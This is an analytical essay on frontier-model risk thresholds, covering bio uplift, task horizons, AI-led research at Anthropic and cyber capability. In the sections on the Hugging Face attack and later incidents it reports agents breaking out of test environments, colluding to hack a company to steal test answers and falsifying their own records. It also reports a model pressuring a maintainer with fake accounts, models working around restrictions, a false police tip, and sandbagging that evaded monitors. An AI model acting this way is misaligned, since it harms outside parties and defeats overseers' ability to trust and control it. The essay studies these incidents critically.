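When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it placed the model below that threshold but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The threshold requires a model to replace specialists, so a model that greatly helps them can still fall below it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about novel weapons, because the model still had several weaknesses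 that limited its ability to substitute for scarce experts.

Outsiders have little evidence to check these decisions against. Anthropic included two uplift trials in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. After reviewing the later decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR called for more evaluations with human participants, new tests for novel weapons, and independent risk assessments. Successive judgements are also harder to compare because Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons between its last two Risk Reports (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

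In the meantime, Anthropic restricts who can use the model without biology safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has the safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This is sensible if trained users gain the most and Anthropic can distinguish careful laboratories from dangerous ones when it vets them.

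### What forecasters expect

Uplift is only one part of the risk, so some researchers have asked experts to estimate the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming models had gained several specified abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

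Over ten years, assuming the risk stays constant, those figures correspond to

1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%

1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

A separate analysis, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered only attackers working alone. It estimated that AI might raise the yearly chance of their causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives the assumed size of an average epidemic:

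12,000 / 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the analysis and arrived at similar medians, but all of them were highly uncertain.

These numbers rest on judgement, and forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. WISH Pittsburgh reports that most forecasters in the institute's study didn't expect AI to surpass humans on the virology test until after 2030, although it had already done so. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and forecasters overestimated how much models would help novices. They predicted that 12% of those without models and 27% of those with them would finish the central tasks.

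That makes the 1.5% difficult to interpret. Someone who imagined models passing the virology test in the 2030s may have pictured models that were also very good at coaching beginners. Models passed the test years earlier, when they still often gave beginners bad advice. So the early pass alone doesn't justify raising an estimate all the way to 1.5%, though the stronger models of 2026 may justify more of the increase. I think Anterola and colleagues are right that the evidence is too limited to turn such estimates into a numerical threshold.

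In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters considered models that would let 10% or 50% of non-experts synthesise influenza. In both cases, they expected the risk to return close to its baseline if developers kept frontier models' weights private and made the models resistant to jailbreaks, and if major economies also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A single developer can protect its own model, but it can't stop a competitor from publishing weights or make a supplier check who is buying DNA.

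## Whether autonomous systems cause harm that nobody asked for

Autonomy has no equivalent of an uplift trial, so researchers measure how much an agent can do alone and look separately for signs that it would do something harmful without being told to. Until 2026 most signs came from artificial tests. Since July they have also come from agents that attacked real companies and interfered with real websites.

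### How long a task a model can finish

METR's method for measuring task horizon starts with people. Skilled workers complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR can fit a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

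METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply that b is about 0.6, and the same curve gives a horizon of 18 minutes at 90%.

The right number depends on the danger. A company that leaves an agent alone with its customers' files needs it to succeed nearly every time, so the 12-hour figure is far too flattering. An agent that can attempt something harmful repeatedly, and needs to succeed only once, is a different case. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, twenty attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

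1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It also reports that Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. If the horizon has doubled twice since that model was announced in April, the best models of December 2026 could work for about 64 hours.

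METR's existing tasks couldn't confirm such a figure, because 16 hours was already near the top of what they could measure. This makes it awkward to use task horizon as a threshold, since a level such as Microsoft's, at multiple days of human labour, is about the measurable limit. METR describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

The tasks also have clear answers that a program can check, unlike much real work. A model that finishes a 16-hour programming task may be much worse at a 16-hour negotiation. If an agent passes by tampering with the checking program and nobody notices, the measured horizon is too long.

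### How much of its own research Anthropic has handed over

Task horizon is an indirect guide to automated AI research. Anthropic tried to measure such research directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each one on a scale from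 no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

Claude therefore both did the work and rated it. A rater from the same family of models might miss the same errors, or overrate work that looks like its own. If Anthropic used the same method both times, the rise from under 1% to 26% is harder to dismiss than either number alone.

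The share of work that AI leads also doesn't tell us how much faster the research goes. Suppose all tasks take equally long and people do them one after another. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. If Claude's help also made the remaining work 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 2.0. So the same 26% is compatible with a modest gain and with a doubling, depending on what happens in the collaborative work.

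Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In an outside review from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because later evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research.

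### Why Anthropic rewrote its threshold

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if models could replace its research staff or if AI progress doubles in speed. The doubling counts only if the pace is twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to produce still more acceleration if it continues.

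Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 to match its intentions better, describing the changes as mostly clarifications. It revised the threshold again in July because its staff had run into the harder question of what to do if progress wasn't accelerating but would have been much slower without AI.

Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year on some index. Growth in computing power then slows enough to cut the gain to 5 points, but AI systems doing research make up the difference. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the observed pace is still 10 points a year. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If other factors kept cancelling out AI's contribution, progress might continue at a steady rate.

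That answer is reasonable for its purpose, but it moves the threshold away from the logic of misuse uplift. A biology threshold depends on what a novice could do without the model. After the July revision, a company could depend on AI for half its progress and remain below the research threshold, as long as its total progress looked ordinary. Anthropic concedes in the same revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

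### Whether progress has doubled

METR then tried to answer the question with far better access than outsiders usually get. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

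METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's separate estimate, in its August Risk Report, compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain than the public one.

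| Estimate | Speed relative to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report in August | Significantly faster, but not yet double |
| Anthropic, private version | Just below double, with more than double "plausible" |
| METR, from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR, from the capabilities index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
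| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests two possible explanations for the puzzling result in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though very tentatively. Taken at face value, that means AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without it, progress would run at about 1.18 times the old pace, and

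1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

So progress would be about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it, while total progress was 1.9 times as fast as in the past. The definition of a threshold of two needs to state which comparison applies. Both figures are below two, but the confidence interval runs from clearly below two to well above it, so we can't be sure the threshold hasn't been met.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

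Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did so to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is understandable, but the redactions matter more because the result is so close to the threshold.

None of this has hurt anyone yet. To find out whether agents do harmful things unprompted, we have to look at what they have done, because even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that they do.

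### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests so the test would measure their ability. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and had mistakenly given some agents impossible tasks.

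METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked.

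OpenAI's agents reached a production database and read the answers to the test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening and had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' systems.

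Safeguards against misuse made it harder to respond to the attack. Hugging Face's security team tried to use Claude models to analyse the attack logs, but Claude's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack code. The team had to run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. A filter that can't distinguish an attacker from a victim protects against misuse but somewhat weakens the defence against harm from autonomous systems.

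OpenAI (2026) said in an update that month that it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the prototype was the main driver of the attack and was never intended for release. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its training systems and strengthened its alignment training. It now requires models in Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

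OpenAI says its retrospective tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that the company removed its safeguards and then learned that they matter. But developers have to remove safeguards from every model they test to find out what it can do, so they can't avoid the setting in which the attack happened, though they can contain it much better.

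### How quickly the agents joined

If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, about 4% of the agents used the message board and a little over 2% attacked Hugging Face. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

These two rates have very different implications. If the agents had misbehaved independently, 2% would be a fairly stable estimate of the share that will misbehave next time. But many of these agents attacked because they had found the others, so the total depended on one agent setting up a meeting place. There might have been only a handful of isolated attempts without that meeting place, or thousands if it had been easier to use. An expected-harm estimate that treats each run as an independent trial would not account for this.

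Cooperation also let the agents do more. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the rest.

### A test with bait

OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a follow-up test with "honeypots", off-limits targets that an agent might attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access them in 56% of runs. Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, never did.

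OpenAI ran both models in a simulated environment with safeguards that could observe but not intervene, and instructed them to develop exploits. The 56% therefore describes Sol's behaviour under those conditions, not how often it attacks things in ordinary use. Still, the July behaviour wasn't a one-off, since OpenAI reproduced something like it more than half the time.

Astra's result of zero is good news, and other results support it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so a more capable model evidently doesn't have to behave worse.

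A clean sample doesn't rule out a low rate of attempts, which could still add up to many across thousands of agents. The comparison was also with Sol, not the prototype that mainly drove the attack. A test of separate runs also wouldn't show whether Astra would join hundreds of other agents that were already misbehaving, which was the more worrying part of the original incident.

OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so undetected. OpenAI saw this when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that Astra conceals anything by choice. But it makes a clean record from Astra somewhat less reassuring than one from a model whose reasoning is easier to read.

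### Claude and the outside world

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident that July, which it described in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

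The institute tested whether the model attacked because it thought the scenario was a simulation. It reran the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed what the testers told it, so the result doesn't fully rule out this explanation. But a model that attacks whenever it suspects a test is unsafe to test on a live network.

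Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment of the incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but the police objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

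Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent many repeats, but some of the actions happened during ordinary internal use, where agents may need the internet to do their jobs.

Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, well behind the best models of the time. The incident was minor because an agent that weak can do little more than take up an afternoon of a detective's time. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a capability threshold to mark where unrequested actions begin, because a threshold low enough to include Haiku 4.5 would cover almost every agent in use.

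Meta also reported that its AI had gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Companies have a reason to look harder for such incidents after a scandal, so a cluster of reports in a few months doesn't prove that agents were getting worse.

Anthropic's monitoring figures better show what happens on an ordinary day. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and its real-time monitor blocked about one action in every 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checks and passed the 50 or so most serious to people. Many blocked actions were presumably harmless mistakes or false alarms, and the figures omit anything the monitors missed.

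### What the agents were trying to do

People who fear an AI takeover worry about a model that hides a lasting aim of its own until it can act on it. The Hugging Face agents left an unusually detailed record of their reasoning, which mostly points to the more ordinary aim of getting their work to pass. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and went ahead anyway.

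At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it minor. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than a human. This is some evidence that the agents were not plotting against people, but it is less comforting for a company that relies on those records, because a false entry misleads a human reader just as well.

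Some agents risked their own tasks for the group, so the pursuit of individual scores doesn't fully explain their behavior. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help other agents. Nobody had asked for this help, and it seems to have made the attack larger. But a readiness to help whichever agents are nearby isn't a stable hidden aim. To establish such an aim, the investigators would need to find the same purpose in different settings, including ones with no scorer to fool.

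They had little chance to look for one, because the three of them worked at OpenAI for six days in total and the earlier training incidents were outside their remit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry would require researchers to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what caused the behaviour.

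In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. "Warning shot" seems fair, because hundreds of agents did something harmful that nobody had requested, and they knew it was wrong. But the damage was far from catastrophic, and going from stealing test answers to a takeover would require abilities and aims that these agents didn't display.

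### Whether any threshold would have caught this

These incidents alone would not clearly have met any developer's autonomy threshold. OpenAI has no High or Critical level for long-range autonomy, the most relevant ability here. Its self-improvement levels concern research output, and its exploratory tier for loss of control requires a model to evade detection reliably. The incidents didn't test this, because nobody was watching the agents.

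The second test for OpenAI's Critical cyber level comes closer, since it covers a model that, given a general goal, can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets. The Hugging Face agents had even less direction. But they relied partly on ordinary misconfigurations, so the target may not have been well defended. OpenAI also later named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level.

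Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings already requires it to report on its models' behaviour, so the Claude incidents are evidence for reports it already has to write. In August, before it disclosed the website cases, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Google's stealth level might be the easiest to trigger, because Google would struggle to rule out a significant loss of human control over a model whose copies had secretly organised a break-in and falsified some of their records.

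An attack reveals only a minimum level of ability, which may be well below the threshold. Thresholds also refer to "a model", and testers usually assess one agent at a time. At Hugging Face, the relevant ability came from several hundred agents working together, each of which could have passed such a test.

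## Cyber capability, where uplift and autonomy overlap

Misuse uplift and autonomy are hardest to separate in hacking. A poisoner with excellent advice still has to work in a laboratory, but a person who wants to break into a company's network can hand the whole job to an agent. Someone who knows nothing about hacking has almost no chance without the model, and with it has roughly the agent's own success rate, so

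uplift ≈ P(agent succeeds alone) − 0

For someone who couldn't break in without an AI agent, the uplift equals what the agent can do on its own. A professional hacker, who might have got in anyway, gains little on any single target. But the agent saves days of work, and the professional can use that time to attack more targets.

### What the wording measures

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software should prevent. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't had a chance to fix. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two tests, one about finding and exploiting zero-days and the other about carrying out whole attacks. The table compares these tests with the other companies' wording.

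| Level | What a model must do | Comparison | Human attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber uplift | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | World without generative AI | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably protected targets | None | No |
| OpenAI, Critical (exploits) | Exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention | None | No |
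| OpenAI, Critical (attacks) | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets | None | Only to set a general goal |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None | Not settled |

Anterola and colleagues treat cyber as a misuse risk, defined as AI helping a human cause harm. They classify Google's level as based on outcomes and uplift, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels as based on capability. In their view, Google's level and High describe roughly the same harm, but a model could still reach High without reaching Google's level if defenders used AI so well that automated attacks did no extra damage. A chatbot that gave criminal gangs superb advice but could not act might add enough harm to reach Google's level, though it would never reach Critical.

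Google defines misuse as threat actors using a deployed or stolen model. An agent that hacked another company without being asked would therefore fall outside Google's cyber domain, however good it was at hacking. Google would have to deal with it under the stealth level or the research levels.

Anthropic once planned to have a cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy covered models that could "significantly enhance or automate" destructive attacks, which includes both uplift and autonomy. But Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. It removed the category from version 3.0 in February 2026 without settling either question, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Anthropic still tests models for hacking ability, but its policy doesn't specify a result that would commit it to adding safeguards.

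Anthropic did give a reason for weakening its promise to pause training in the same version, citing the collective action problem in a passage that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes. That reason could justify softening any promise to stop, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic kept a threshold for biological weapons and dropped cyberattacks from the policy.

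Anthropic has nevertheless held models back because of their hacking ability. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". A developer can add safeguards without having a threshold, but outsiders then can't check the decision against anything the company wrote beforehand.

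### A 32-step attack

Some of the best public evidence on automated hacking comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent must scout the network, steal passwords, exploit flaws and move from machine to machine to extract data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

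The attack has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that these fall into nine milestones, so an agent that gets partway still earns some credit. Full completion requires all 32 steps. The table gives the average number of steps completed with a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Release | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
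| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The first version AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the 6 of 10 result comes from a later version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a network no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. It reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than the earlier figure. By then defenders had lost much of the head start they had hoped to get from Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

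Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56% for a model with 2 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for one with 6. Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate of up to about 31%. Anterola and colleagues list the models that never finished as below 5%, but the completions alone can't support a bound that low. The step counts are better evidence that something changed in April, since the earlier models usually stopped halfway or sooner.

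The results also depend on how many tokens an agent may use. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in budget adds about the same amount. With a 59% gain, a model that averaged 10 steps at 10 million tokens would average about 16 at 100 million. If the pattern continued, the average would reach about 22 at a billion.

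A well-funded attacker can therefore get more autonomy out of the same model than a poorly funded one. Setting the token budget in an autonomy test is much like choosing the actor in an uplift threshold, and a result that doesn't state the budget is hard to interpret.

AISI also measures task horizon on shorter hacking problems, at an 80% success rate and with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest problems, so AISI couldn't tell how far their horizons extended. Without the token limit, it couldn't calculate a horizon at all.

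AISI ran these tests in easy conditions. It gave the agents network access at the start, no defenders fought back, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company, and it is building tests with active defences. AISI also told the agents to attack, so a full completion shows what a malicious user could do with the model, and what the model could do if it attacked unprompted, but not how likely either is.

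### Floors for the whole industry

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for cyber capability at each of three stages: carrying out multi-step attacks with some assistance, finding flaws autonomously, and breaking into well-protected targets from start to finish without help.

A model would reach the lowest floor if it completed The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens and with the software and number of attempts fixed in advance. The paper uses zero to avoid having to defend a particular percentage. For the discovery stage, it suggests CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, on which the best systems then succeeded about 20% of the time. AI systems had already found 203 zero-days in open-source software, which the paper counts as passing the discovery stage for that kind of target.

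The rule for the lowest floor has a statistical problem. Anterola and colleagues don't want one lucky run to decide the matter, so they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. But with that kind of interval, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. For 1 success in 10 it is about 0.25%. The rule therefore comes down to whether the model ever finishes, and that depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% would reach the floor about 10% of the time in 10 attempts and about 63% of the time in 100:

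1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A required rate, such as a lower limit of 5%, would fix this, although someone would then have to defend the 5%.

The lowest floor also no longer distinguishes the leading models, since two had passed it before the proposal appeared. The remaining decisions concern well-protected targets, but The Last Ones has no defenders. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the higher floors now matter most, but their proposal has no comparable public test for the highest.

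Their proposal also shows how far misuse and autonomy thresholds have merged. They estimate the harm from cyber misuse by counting human attackers, then set floors based on how much a model can do without a human attacker.

### Attackers who used agents

Criminals and spies have already used agents in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. It divided the attacks into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm.

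Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Many security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other defenders would need to check the story, and it was unclear how anyone could measure a percentage of the work. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. It reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

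Even if the 80% to 90% figure is right, it doesn't measure uplift, because a state agency has trained hackers who might have broken into the same organisations themselves. The figure is more useful for estimating how many attacks a team can attempt. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, and their time limits the number of attacks, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a case that looks more like ordinary uplift. One criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, a job that would normally take a team. In both cases, a person decided to attack and an AI agent did most of the work. A policy limited to harm without human direction would therefore miss both attacks, and tests of only the quality of a chatbot's advice would badly underestimate them.

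### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It also committed to slowing the model's development. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had done so over cyber concerns.

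On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. The evidence included automated tests and attacks on real software, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it more fully.

Not all of the automated results were reliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days.

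The most persuasive evidence came from long attacks on a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts could stop Astra for safety reasons and check its results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could run up to 64 sub-agents at once. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

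This is close to a direct test of the words "without human intervention". It is weaker evidence for the rest of the definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". There were only two successes, though both were against important systems, a browser and an operating system.

The security company Irregular also tested Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate on long, multi-stage attacks rose from 27% to 59%. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its browser challenge, Irregular switched off the sandbox that normally contains an attack.

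OpenAI could probably have defended a High rating by reading its definition strictly. It chose the more cautious reading, which seems right when tests show only the minimum a model can do.

### Whether OpenAI had to halt

OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never fully halted development. In August it held back a large training run but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after confirming the rating.

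OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in early August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached it. For a model that seems likely to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards, which it did. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it believed its safeguards were good enough for release, so it no longer had a reason to halt.

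This defence would work for almost any model, because OpenAI decides when the evidence is strong enough to confirm a rating and can prepare safeguards while it gathers more. If confirmation always comes after the safeguards are ready, the duty to halt never applies. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed its finding to avoid a halt. A firmer rule would start the halt when the company can no longer rule out Critical capability, and let work resume once it has either ruled it out or specified the safeguards.

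OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document when Astra reached that level. With the release, it published a summary of the safeguards it had chosen for this model, but such a summary is harder to judge than a standard set in advance.

### Two pathways from one ability

OpenAI prepared for two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm.

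| | Malicious user | Unauthorised action by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A person who wants an attack | An agent that exceeds its instructions |
| Examples | A self-spreading attack on widely used software; disruption of infrastructure; a multibillion-dollar intrusion into financial systems | Gaining unauthorised access; evading security controls; attacking a real outside target |
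| Main safeguards | Refusals, filters, account bans, limited access | Alignment training, isolation, monitoring that can stop a task |
| When the danger starts | Mainly at release | During training and internal testing |

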